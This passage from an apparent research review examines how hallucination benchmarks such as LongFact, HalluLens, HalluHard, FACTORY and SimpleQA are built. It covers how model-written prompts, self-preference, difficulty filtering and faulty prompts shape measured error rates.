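| FActScore biographies | 3.7% to 37.7% | 1.0% to 5.7% |

The best models already have a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact without looking anything up, so newer models have little room to improve. At that level, the checker's mistakes also matter. A checker that wrongly rejected one true claim in a hundred would give a perfect model a measured hallucination rate of 1%.

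The biographies are much harder than LongFact without browsing, but most of the gap disappears when the models can browse. The two models with the worst biography results are o4-mini, which falls from 37.7% to 5.1% with browsing, and o3, which falls from 24.2% to 5.7%. This suggests that the biographies are harder mainly because they include people the models know little about but can look up on the web.

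### What the generator leaves out

Many model-written prompts have a recognisable style. Two examples from LongWiki, a test by Bang and colleagues, are "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion" and "What are the characteristics of Datuk Meringgih in the story Sitti Nurbaya?" Each is a complete sentence that names its subject exactly and is based on an encyclopedia article. Someone with a holiday booked might instead type "is reunion ok to visit after the cyclone", without saying which cyclone or when they are going.

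LongWiki's generator worked from Wikipedia pages, so it could write questions about a minor cyclone. A generator with no document can only write questions about subjects it can name, and those are mostly subjects that many web pages describe. Other models are trained on the same web, so all of them will probably make fewer errors on these questions.

The effect may be larger for some models than for others. When Bang and colleagues sorted questions by how central their Wikipedia pages were, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on the least central pages, but Llama 3.1 405B's hallucination rate stayed fairly steady, partly because it refused more of the hard questions. A set of prompts about familiar subjects would not show this difference.

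Xu and colleagues found a related effect in machine translation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba, which is spoken in Zambia, for translation into English. The Bemba texts were easier to translate when the model also had to supply an English translation than when it wrote only the Bemba. Gemini's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, GPT-4.1's from 5.33 to 4.76 and Claude's from 4.07 to 3.89.

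The models seem to have avoided sentences they couldn't translate. A model that writes both a factual question and its answer may similarly avoid facts it has low confidence in. For LongFact, the model writes only the prompt, so this effect should be weaker.

The same study found that each model's texts were repetitive. The researchers compared every text with the five most similar texts from each model, using a measure of shared letter sequences. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored an average of 37.8 against other GPT-4.1 texts, but 32.3 and 31.6 against texts from the other two models. All three models also used a less varied vocabulary than human writers, even though the instructions asked for different topics, lengths and styles.

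This is only weak evidence about English factuality prompts, because the models are weak in Bemba, and Xu and colleagues say that such repetition is minimal in languages the models handle well. But an English generator can still repeat typical subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower in questions about landmarks.

Repetition makes a score less certain, whether or not it makes the test easier. Suppose a set has *n* prompts in groups of *m* about nearly the same subject, and the correlation between results within a group is *r*. The set then gives about as much information as this many unrelated prompts:

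n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 2,280 prompts fall into groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are equivalent to 760 independent prompts, and the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as it would be if all 2,280 were independent. These numbers are invented, but a benchmark's builder could estimate the real ones by grouping the prompts by subject.

Complete wording might also lower the error rate, because it makes the user's meaning clear. Bang and colleagues instructed their generator to write short questions with enough detail to need no further context. Real requests often lack that detail. The request for restaurants in Fuzhou, for example, mentioned no cuisine or budget. But detail can also make a question harder, because the answer has to fit every part of it.

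The translation study can't settle this. A direct test would be to have someone add the missing context to real user prompts, then use one checker to compare the same models' answers to the original and expanded prompts.

### Whether a generator favours its own family

A generator may write questions that suit itself better than its rivals. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured this with seven models that each wrote tests of mathematics and language understanding. Because the tests differed in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

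relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and one model gets 66% on the human-written test and 72% on the test it wrote itself. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10, which is about what the study found for mathematics.

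Yuan and colleagues then estimated three possible causes separately.

| | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Total self-bias | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Wrong answers in the generator's answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Its choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Its wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three causes add up to more than the total because the researchers measured each in a separate experiment. They also used another model, o3-mini, instead of human annotators for some steps, so the split is approximate.

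The answer key is clearly the largest cause of the self-bias in the study. A model that gets a problem wrong when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, so its wrong answer matches the key and counts as correct. LongFact has no answer key. Its checker compares each claim with search results, so most of this bias shouldn't carry over.

The other two causes could also apply to factuality prompts. Together they add up to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. If the reference models averaged 60%, these would equal 2.7 and 0.8 percentage points, enough to change the order of two closely matched models. It is uncertain whether effects on factuality prompts are this large, because the study tested neither biographies nor long factual answers.

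The bias grows if the generator also judges the answers. Xu and colleagues had each of their three models rank the translations of all three, then compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank the other two gave it. When a model only wrote the texts and an independent program scored the translations, the model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own test than on the other two models' tests. When it also judged the translations, the gap rose to 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first.

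Models used as judges can favour answers from related models as well as their own. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models tended to give higher scores to answers from their own families, even after accounting for answer quality. Bias towards a model's own answers was less consistent. The weaker Claude models hardly favoured theirs, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down.

A factuality checker has less freedom than these judges because it checks whether a web page supports a date or a name. Even so, using a checker from a different model family than the generator is an easy precaution.

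Builders can also use several generators. Yuan and colleagues had models pool their lists of topics, rephrase one another's questions and help correct one another's answer keys. The correlation between model scores on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Using several generators reduces the influence of any single model's habits, but it doesn't help with subjects that none of the models would generate questions about.

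### Generating questions from Wikipedia

A builder can give the generator a document so that its prompts aren't limited to what it learned in training. Bang and colleagues do this in two of the three new tests in their HalluLens benchmark. For the short-answer test, PreciseWikiQA, they started with 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality and sorted them into ten bands by how central each page is in the network of links between pages. They used this as a rough guide to how often a page's content appears in training data.

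They then picked 500 pages at random from each band and one random section from each page. A language model wrote a question to be answered from each section and, in a separate step, answered it using that section. They had the model try again when a question was unanswerable, and dropped questions with answers longer than ten words. This produced 5,000 questions. In a checked sample, 97.2% of the reference answers were correct.

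The process can run again whenever someone tests a model, so there is no fixed set of prompts to memorise. Over three runs, the average standard deviation of the results was under 1.01%, which is small compared with the gaps between most of the models.

The questions were hard for the tested models, which date from 2024. GPT-4o answered 96% of the questions and got 45% of those wrong. Llama 3.1 405B answered 43% and got 27% of those wrong. GPT-4o therefore answered a larger share of all the questions correctly, 53% against 32%, despite its higher hallucination rate.

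LongWiki uses the same pages to generate requests for answers of at least a paragraph. Bang and colleagues took 50 prompts from each of the five most central bands because they expected too many refusals on the others. Their checker searches only Wikipedia for evidence. GPT-4o had the best precision at 71%, followed by Claude 3 Haiku at 65%. Mistral 7B had 39%.

GPT-4o took all three of the model-written tests described so far.

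| Test | What the generator had to work from | GPT-4o's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, browsing off | A topic and example prompts | About 1% of claims |
| LongWiki | A section of a Wikipedia page | 29% of claims |
| PreciseWikiQA | A section of a Wikipedia page | 45% of attempted answers |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because LongFact's checker could search the web while LongWiki's could not, and PreciseWikiQA counts answers instead of claims. But the spread is wide enough to show that knowing a model wrote the prompts is little help in judging how hard a test is. A model writing prompts from memory tends to generate questions about familiar things, while one given a random section of text can write about any detail in it.

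Few people would ask about some of those details. One PreciseWikiQA question asks where the film Honeyland ranked among the best foreign films of 2019 in an IndieWire survey of critics. The answer is in the article, but a typical viewer would be more likely to ask what the film is about or whether it is a documentary.

HalluLens gives good control over how well known the subjects are, but it doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. It weights its ten bands of subjects equally, although people presumably ask about better-known subjects more often. It also leaves out everything without a good Wikipedia page. In WildHallucinations, more than half of the subjects that users mentioned had no Wikipedia page in the evidence.

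### Conversations in demanding fields

LongFact and HalluLens use single questions, whereas people often follow up on an answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of three-turn conversations in law, research, medicine and programming. A person or a model wrote the opening question, and a second language model, playing the user, read the conversation and wrote two follow-ups.

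The 950 opening questions have different origins:

- The 250 legal questions are mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model wrote 50 more, modelled on past California bar exams, and a law student reviewed them.
- GPT-5-mini wrote 250 research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had over 1,000.
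- GPT-5-mini also wrote 250 medical questions, in the style of a written exam, from published clinical guidelines.
- The 200 programming questions follow the method of an earlier study of invented software packages and cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

To save money, Fan and colleagues tested models on 100 questions from each of the first three fields and on all the programming questions, so the published rates are based on 500 conversations. They extracted up to five claims from each answer. In programming, they counted the whole answer as a hallucination if it installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

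| Model | Programming | Medicine | Research | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 63.5% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 30.2% |

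GPT-5 models make errors in about 1% of their claims on LongFact, compared with 75% on HalluHard's research questions. Much of the difference comes from how HalluHard scores claims. Models must cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true.

When GPT-5.2-thinking answered the research questions without web search, 28.1% of its claims failed because of the reference and 73.8% because the cited source didn't support the content. Web search cut reference failures to 6.4%, but content failures only to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues note that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. These rates are a good reason to be cautious about relying on a model's citations, but they don't mean that three quarters of the statements were false.

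The checker adds some uncertainty. On a sample of ten answers, it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of the content judgements, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

The average also depends on weighting the four fields equally. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 has a lower average than GPT-5.2-thinking, but its rate in programming is nearly twice as high. A programmer choosing between them would therefore reverse the ranking in the last column.

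GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions and also served as the judge, yet it was among the worst performers in both fields. It may have had a small advantage, but far less than the self-preference in the translation study. One likely reason is that the questions came from documents and the judge had to check each claim against a source.

The conversations show how hallucination rates change from turn to turn, which single questions can't. In law, research and medicine, the rates rose in later turns. Models sometimes repeated their earlier mistakes, and between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions came up again. In programming the rates fell, apparently because the requests became narrower as the conversation went on.

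Real follow-ups may have a different effect. The simulated user had instructions to ask a "natural, engaging" question that built on the conversation, whereas a real user might point out a mistake, change the subject or paste in an error message. Some opening questions also encourage the model to invent things. One is a request for five Scala libraries that do the same specialised job. If only three exist, the model has to either state that or make up the rest.

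HalluHard is best suited to comparing models on difficult work that needs sources. It covers fields where rare knowledge matters and errors have serious consequences, so its hallucination rates are weak evidence of how often models hallucinate when asked for recipes or travel plans.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Checking is much simpler if the subject of the question is invented. There are no facts to look up, so any specific answer is a hallucination, and the checker only has to decide whether the model gave one.

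The third new test in HalluLens has two parts. For the first, Bang and colleagues combined parts of real names into 8,000 false names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked them against databases of real ones. For the second, language models invented 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused.

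Models often recognised that names they had made up themselves were not real, so using a single model to write the prompts could bias the results. Bang and colleagues therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, rotating the roles among Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo. The ranking of the tested models stayed much the same however the roles were assigned.

The next table shows how often six of the models treated an invented subject as real. The last column shows how often they refused the answerable questions in PreciseWikiQA.

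| Model | Accepted mixed-up names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Refused answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 6.6% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.9% | 76.1% | 1.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B refused five out of six questions about real subjects (last column). It looks much safer than GPT-4o on invented subjects, but its caution may not show that it can tell them from real ones. Claude 3 Sonnet refused over half the answerable questions but still accepted most of the mixed-up names, so frequent refusals don't guarantee that a model will reject such names. A test with invented subjects therefore needs a matching test with real ones.

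*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses invented subjects to test whether the type of question affects hallucination. Its benchmark, SyntHal, has 15 types of question, such as who runs a company or which country a landmark is in, with 200 invented subjects for each. To name the subjects, the researchers had ChatGPT list name parts, removed unsuitable ones, and used a program to combine the rest. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible matches for only five of the 3,000 prompts, all about superheroes.

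The researchers expected models to guess more readily when the link between subject and answer follows a simple pattern inside the model. A language model represents a name as a long list of numbers. For some types of question, a single formula turns the subject's numbers *s* into a good approximation of the answer's numbers *o*:

ô = W × s + b

W and b are the same for every subject of that type. Lu and colleagues fitted the formula on real subjects and measured how much closer ô was than *s* to the direction of *o*. In their examples, the score was 0.94 for landmarks and countries and 0.62 for companies and chief executives.

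Four fairly small models hallucinated more on types with higher scores, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. When asked which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in, a model could answer "United States" without knowing anything about the building. Naming the head of an invented company is harder, though one model answered "Golan Vekstein". Lu and colleagues stress that a correlation doesn't prove that the formula causes the guessing.

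Even when a benchmark's subjects are invented, its mix of questions still affects the measured hallucination rate. A set full of questions about invented countries would give these models a higher rate than a set about invented chief executives.

Overall, Llama 3.1 8B gave a specific answer to about 20% of the SyntHal questions, compared with 64% for Mistral Small 3 and 68% for the much larger Mistral Large. Lu and colleagues warn against generalising from such figures, partly because the figures changed with the instructions. In the main tests, the researchers told every model to answer with a single short phrase, which leaves little room to explain that a name is unfamiliar.

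Another problem is that some of the names belong to real people. One question asks who Emily Brown's father is, and there are certainly people called Emily Brown, even if a search of Wikipedia doesn't find them. A specific answer would still be a guess, but the best reply may be to ask which Emily Brown the user means.

People do ask chatbots about things that don't exist, for instance when they misremember a title or repeat a rumour, but they probably ask about obscure real things more often. To compare how models handle the two, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, including some about little-known artworks and rarely cited papers and others about works they had made up. The models they tested declined to answer more often when the work was invented and guessed more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suspect that a model has seen just enough about an obscure work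 to prompt a guess. A model could therefore do well on SyntHal and still mislead someone who asks about a painter from a small local gallery.

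## Removing faulty prompts and selecting for difficulty

Benchmark builders rarely publish every prompt they collect. They remove faulty ones, such as questions with no answer. Many also use difficulty filtering, which keeps only the prompts on which some chosen models did badly. These steps can change a score more than the choice between real and model-written prompts does.

### FACTORY

In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a large set of model-written prompts at Meta. They used the titles in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, about 33 million entries, to retrieve passages from MassiveDS, a huge text collection. Language models, mainly from Meta's Llama family, wrote questions from the passages and answered them. The researchers dropped questions that the models found unanswerable from the passages. They checked the answers to the remaining questions with a version of VeriScore that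 searches MassiveDS instead of Google, and kept a prompt only if the Llama models' factual precision on it was below 60%.

Next, 39 human annotators reviewed the prompts, spending about five minutes on each. A prompt had to ask for facts, make sense on its own, be answerable from trustworthy public sources, have an answer that doesn't change over time, and not invite an unsafe reply. The annotators edited or rejected about 20% of the prompts, leaving 10,156. From these, Chen and colleagues selected a "hard" split of 421 prompts on which Claude and GPT models had only about 50% precision.

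They then compared FACTORY with LongFact and the Hard tier of FactBench. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the prompts using 20 retrieved passages per prompt. For every model and prompt set, human annotators took 100 random sentences from the answers and searched the web for evidence supporting each claim. The precision figures are approximate because the paper gives them in a chart and rounds them in the text.

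| Prompt set | Who wrote the prompts | How the builders selected them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-4 | Removed near-duplicates | Over 90% for most models |
| FactBench, Hard tier | Chatbot users | Kept those with the worst answers | About 85% |
| FACTORY | Mainly Llama models | Kept those with precision below 60%, then had people revise them | About 75% |
| FACTORY, hard split | Mainly Llama models | Also kept only those that Claude and GPT models did badly on | About 60% |

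The easiest and hardest prompt sets in this comparison were both written by models, with the users' prompts in between. So model-written prompts can be harder than real ones, even when the real ones come from a tier filtered for difficulty. The last two rows show the effect of selection most clearly. Both sets have the same source, generator and annotators, but precision is about 15 points lower on the hard split.

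Each model's figure is uncertain because it is based on only 100 sentences. If each sentence contained two independent claims, the margin of error at 75% precision would be about 6 percentage points. Chance could explain part of the difference between LongFact and FactBench for a single model, but it is a less plausible explanation for the two larger drops.

FACTORY's generator was instructed to avoid "why" and "how" questions and anything about an event's impact or significance, so the benchmark's difficulty doesn't come from the explanatory questions that are common on forums. The finished prompts ask for details, such as what challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team did in league and cup competitions.

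### How far the result can be trusted

Three of the six tested models, or close relatives of them, helped select the prompts. Claude and GPT models selected the hard split, and Chen and colleagues then tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o on it. Llama 4 Maverick, which was also tested, was one of the two Llama models used to build the full set. The comparison is therefore unfair to these three models relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, which had no part in the selection.

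The later study *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check. It used the standard version of VeriScore to score answers to all three sets from models that had no search results.

| Model | LongFact | FactBench, Hard tier | FACTORY, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.0% | 62.9% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 73.6% | 62.2% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.3% | 50.1% | 14.8% |
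| QwQ 32B | 56.7% | 46.1% | 13.9% |

None of these four models helped to choose FACTORY's prompts, yet all of them did far worse on its hard split than on the other two sets, so selection against Claude and GPT models can't fully explain the gap. Longer answers don't explain it either. DeepSeek V3 made roughly 57 claims per answer on LongFact, 54 on FactBench and 49 on FACTORY, as estimated from its precision and average number of supported claims.

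The levels are much lower than in the human evaluation, where the models had retrieved passages and people judged the claims. The later study also gives leading models' precision on FACTORY as about 40%, but 40% is the share of unsupported claims. Neither set of figures gives the share of false claims. The unsupported 40% on the hard split includes claims that a search failed to settle.

This matters more for FACTORY than for most sets, because its first filter relied on an automatic checker with a fixed body of evidence, MassiveDS. If MassiveDS had little text on a subject, the checker would have found little support even for a true answer, and the prompt would have looked difficult. The filter therefore probably favours subjects with little written about them, as well as subjects the models often get wrong. The human annotators could correct some of these mistakes by searching the whole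 web, but a true claim about a minor football club, for example, may not be on any page they could find.

### Breaking the prompts into simpler ones

FACTORY's prompts are longer and more specific than those in LongFact and FactBench. To find out whether the detail made them hard, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 100 prompts from the hard split and had a model replace each with short, general questions about its proper nouns, an average of two per prompt. The question about Benni McCarthy would become something like "Tell me about Benni McCarthy" and "Tell me about Cape Town City FC". GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered both versions without retrieved passages, and VeriScore scored the answers.

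Precision was clearly higher on the simpler prompts, but still low compared with precision on existing benchmarks. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the subjects, which are so obscure that the models make unsupported claims even when asked for basic information.

Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to the need to reason across several facts. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the models lack the relevant knowledge. When asked about Benni McCarthy in general, a model can stick to the well-documented parts of his playing career. The original question limits it to a few seasons as a coach, about which it may know nothing. Asking for each detail in a separate question could distinguish the two explanations. If the models still failed, missing knowledge would be the cause.

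### How faulty prompts look like hallucinations

Chen and colleagues also examined LongFact and FactBench for faults and published six examples.

| Prompt | Set | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Emilia Chico? | LongFact | Can't be answered |
| What was the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas? | LongFact | False premise |
| Can you provide an overview of the International Monetary Fund? | LongFact | Too easy |
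| What are the strongest countries in Civilization 5? | FactBench, Hard tier | Subjective |
| The latest 50 kernel versions and release times of Linux | FactBench, Hard tier | Changes over time |
| What might happen if VAT on public transport fell, for example from 25% to 10%? (shortened) | FactBench, Hard tier | Hypothetical |

Five of the six can lower a model's score for reasons other than ignorance, in different ways.

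Emilia Chico isn't well known, so a search finds little to confirm or refute what a model writes about her. A response that only states a lack of information about her contains no claims and is excluded from the average, while an invented biography is included and its claims count as unsupported. The prompt therefore detects fabrication, but no model can get credit for a correct answer.

Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, almost three centuries before the United States existed. A model that accepts the premise of an American role has to invent one, so its claims about that role will be false. A model that points out the mistake should score well, because a search easily confirms the date. A low score on this prompt shows that a model failed to identify the error, but it may still answer other questions about the treaty accurately.

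No source can settle the question about which country is strongest in the game Civilization 5. Chen and colleagues argue that a checker finds no evidence for such opinions and marks them inconclusive, which lowers precision even though the prompt isn't harder. How much this matters depends on the checker. VeriScore, which Song and colleagues designed to skip opinions, should check only factual claims, such as what bonus a country gets in the game. Any opinions it fails to skip would still count against the model.

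VeriScore should also skip most predictions about VAT, because its instructions exclude hypotheticals. This exclusion doesn't help with the Linux request, which asks for fifty version numbers and their dates. A model without web access can list only the versions it saw in training, and a checker that searches the web today will find a newer list, even though the model's answer might have been perfect a year earlier.

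The question about the International Monetary Fund has no such fault, but Chen and colleagues object that a model with retrieved passages can answer it by repeating the opening of the Wikipedia article. This makes the prompt useless for separating strong models, though it can still help estimate everyday accuracy.

The audit estimates how common only one of these faults is, subjective prompts. Chen and colleagues counted words such as "best" and "top" and estimated that 16% of the prompts in FactBench's Hard tier, or about 85 of 532, ask for opinions. The estimate is crude because this method would count a question about a car's top speed and could miss the Civilization question, which contains neither word.

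We can still work out whether subjective prompts could explain why FactBench scores lower than LongFact. Suppose precision on the other 84% of prompts were 90%, as on LongFact. For the overall figure to be 85%, precision on the subjective prompts would have to be

(85 − 0.84 × 90) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 59%

if all answers had about the same number of claims. A drop that large is possible, but it seems a lot for a checker that is supposed to ignore opinions. Subjective prompts probably explain some of the 5-point difference and leave the rest to other causes.

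### Whether to remove them

Real users ask questions like those the audit faulted. The three FactBench examples come from people's conversations with chatbots, and presumably someone wanted to know which country to play. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had also screened their prompts for whether Google results could verify an answer, and all three passed. Removing such prompts makes the score easier to interpret, but the score then applies only to users who ask clear, answerable questions about settled facts.

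How much removing faulty prompts changes the measured error rate depends on how common they are and how badly models handle them. If 15% of users' prompts are faulty, and a model's error rate is 40% on those and 8% on the rest, its overall rate is 12.8%. Removing the faulty prompts from the benchmark would lower the measured rate to 8%, but users would still encounter the errors.

The LongFact examples are different because GPT-4 wrote them, and there is no reason to think that anyone wanted to know about Emilia Chico, so removing them does not make the set less realistic. If a builder wants to test false premises, it would be better to collect ones that people actually hold, like the one in the question about how jellyfish manage without a nervous system.

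A benchmark builder who wants to describe real use could keep the awkward prompts and score them separately. For a prompt with a false premise, the score could be the share of answers that correct it. For a request about the latest software, the checker could judge the answer as of a stated date. For a request for an opinion, it could check only the facts offered in support. The builder could then publish separate scores for the clear questions and for all prompts.

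Some benchmark builders rewrite a prompt instead of deleting it, but this also makes it less like what people type. A user might ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*. SimpleQA's rules would require adding "in Season 13" to the end so that the answer stays true.

### Selecting the prompts with the most errors

Difficulty filtering has a statistical effect that occurs even if no prompt is harder than any other. Suppose a builder has 10,000 prompts, a model makes 20 claims in answer to each, and every claim has a 10% chance of being false. The average answer has two false claims, but by chance some have none and some have five or more. The probability of exactly *k* false claims is

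C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 20 claims. Adding this up for five or more gives 4.3%, or about 430 prompts. If the builder keeps only those, their answers contain an average of 5.3 false claims, so the measured error rate is about 27%. But when the same model answers the 430 prompts again, its error rate goes back to about 10%, because the prompts were never harder. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

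Real prompts do differ in difficulty, so a filter usually finds some that are truly hard. The second column of figures shows what happens if 8,000 prompts have a 5% error rate and 2,000 have a 30% error rate, which gives the same overall average.

| | All prompts equally hard | Two levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate, all prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Prompts with five or more false claims | About 430 | About 1,550 |
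| Error rate in the answers used for selection | 27% | 34% |
| Error rate when the model answers again | 10% | 30% |

In both cases the first error rate on the selected prompts is high, and only a second run can show whether the filter found difficult prompts. A benchmark builder should therefore select prompts with one set of answers and measure error rates with another. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of whether models can improve themselves, selected problems that a model solved in 25% to 75% of eight attempts, and measured the solve rate again in a separate run of 128 attempts per problem. The average moved only from 52.2% to 55.2%. It would probably have moved more if the study had kept only the hardest problems, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out in a middle band.

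FactBench's published scores avoid most of this inflation because the builders selected prompts using old answers in the log, then scored newer models on new answers. Some prompts were probably selected only because a chatbot happened to answer them unusually badly, which makes the set easier than the selection scores suggest. FACTORY's results are consistent with the same effect. Every prompt had precision below 60% when the Llama models answered it, but the later average was about 75%, and the hard split rose from about 50% to about 60%. Some of the rise may be regression to the mean, but the tested models and the checking method also changed, so we can't tell how much.

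### Filtering concentrates the mistakes

Difficulty filtering also increases the share of faulty prompts, since models tend to fail on those too. Suppose 300 of 10,000 prompts are faulty, and a model fails on 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. If a builder keeps only the prompts the model fails, 270 faulty prompts and 970 sound ones remain, so the faulty share rises from 3% to 22%.

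The same problem occurs in other kinds of tests. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images, tested four models on 2,200 generated questions. There were 147 questions that none of the models could answer. These might be hard, ambiguous or invalid, so people had to review them, along with the 866 that only one or two models got right.

Human review therefore helps most after the filter. FACTORY's annotators worked after the first filter but before the hard split was selected. If they missed a fault in 1% of the 10,156 prompts, about 100 faulty prompts remained. If half of those ended up in the hard split, they would make up 12% of it. A second review of the hard split's 421 prompts, at five minutes each, would take about 35 hours.

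### SimpleQA and its corrections

SimpleQA shows the effects of filtering and of corrections separately. Human trainers at OpenAI wrote its 4,326 questions, as Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Bang and colleagues wrongly describe the questions as generated by language models. While writing, a trainer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

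That filter is fairly weak. FACTS Parametric, a later test from Google, kept a question only if five models all failed it. If every model is equally likely to fail and the failures are independent, the two rules keep very different questions.

| Chance that a model fails on the question | Kept if at least one of four fails | Kept if all five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 94% | 3% |
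| 80% | 99.8% | 33% |

Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the difference is smaller in practice. Still, SimpleQA's rule keeps many questions that GPT-4 usually answers correctly, while the stricter rule removes nearly all of them.

Wei and colleagues used Claude's results to check that the questions weren't hard only for GPT models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of them right and GPT-4o 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both. However, Claude declined to answer 35%, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. The filter may have put GPT-4o at a disadvantage, but Claude's higher accuracy may also come from skipping the questions it was least likely to get right.

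A second trainer answered every question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only those on which the two agreed. A third trainer then answered a random sample of 1,000, and 2.8% had a real problem. One question didn't specify driving or flying distance between two cities. Another asked about John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which the Pacific National Exhibition had displayed in two different years.

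In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google then cleaned the set and recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score after each step. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Remove questions with shared sources and near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
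| Remove questions whose sources restrict use by AI developers | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Drop questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The first and last scores are almost the same, even though more than three quarters of the questions were removed. In between, corrections raised the score by 4.4 points and a final difficulty filter lowered it by 2.8. Comparing only the first and last scores could therefore make the faults in SimpleQA seem unimportant.

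The first step dealt with overrepresented subjects. SimpleQA had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because one trainer had found an easy way to produce hard questions. Each question was legitimate, but together they accounted for 2.7% of the score.

Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) while resolving conflicts between sources. That is about four times the share of faulty questions Wei and colleagues had estimated, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the two teams applied different criteria. In earlier steps, Haas and colleagues had also preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and this kind of selection concentrates faulty questions.

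The final filter's effect on the score is mostly arithmetic. If a model gets a share *a* of the questions right, and we remove a share *d* that it got right, its new score is

(a − d) ÷ (1 − d)

The last step removed 73 of 1,073 questions, or 6.8%, while the model stayed the same. Starting from 58.4%, the formula gives 55.4%, very close to the 55.6% that Haas and colleagues report. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F1 is almost the same as its share of correct answers.

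Models that helped with the filtering, or were related to those that did, tended to lose the most points. Compared with the original set, scores on SimpleQA Verified were 3.5 points lower for GPT-4o, 4.0 lower for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 lower for Claude Sonnet 4, but 1.9 higher for o3 and 2.9 higher for o4-mini. The gap between o3 and GPT-4o grew from 11.6 points to 17.0. Cleaning the questions may explain some of this, but we would expect this pattern if a filter keeps the questions that particular models get wrong.

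### Hard for which models

A prompt can be hard for the models used to select it and easy for others. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives an extreme example from legal multiple-choice tests. To find questions that give away their answers, it showed models only the answer options. After filtering, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option for only 20.4% of the remaining items, while GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, got 51.5%. This shows that filtering with one model may be a poor guide to how another will perform, although the test measures guessing from clues in the options and so isn't direct evidence about factual knowledge.

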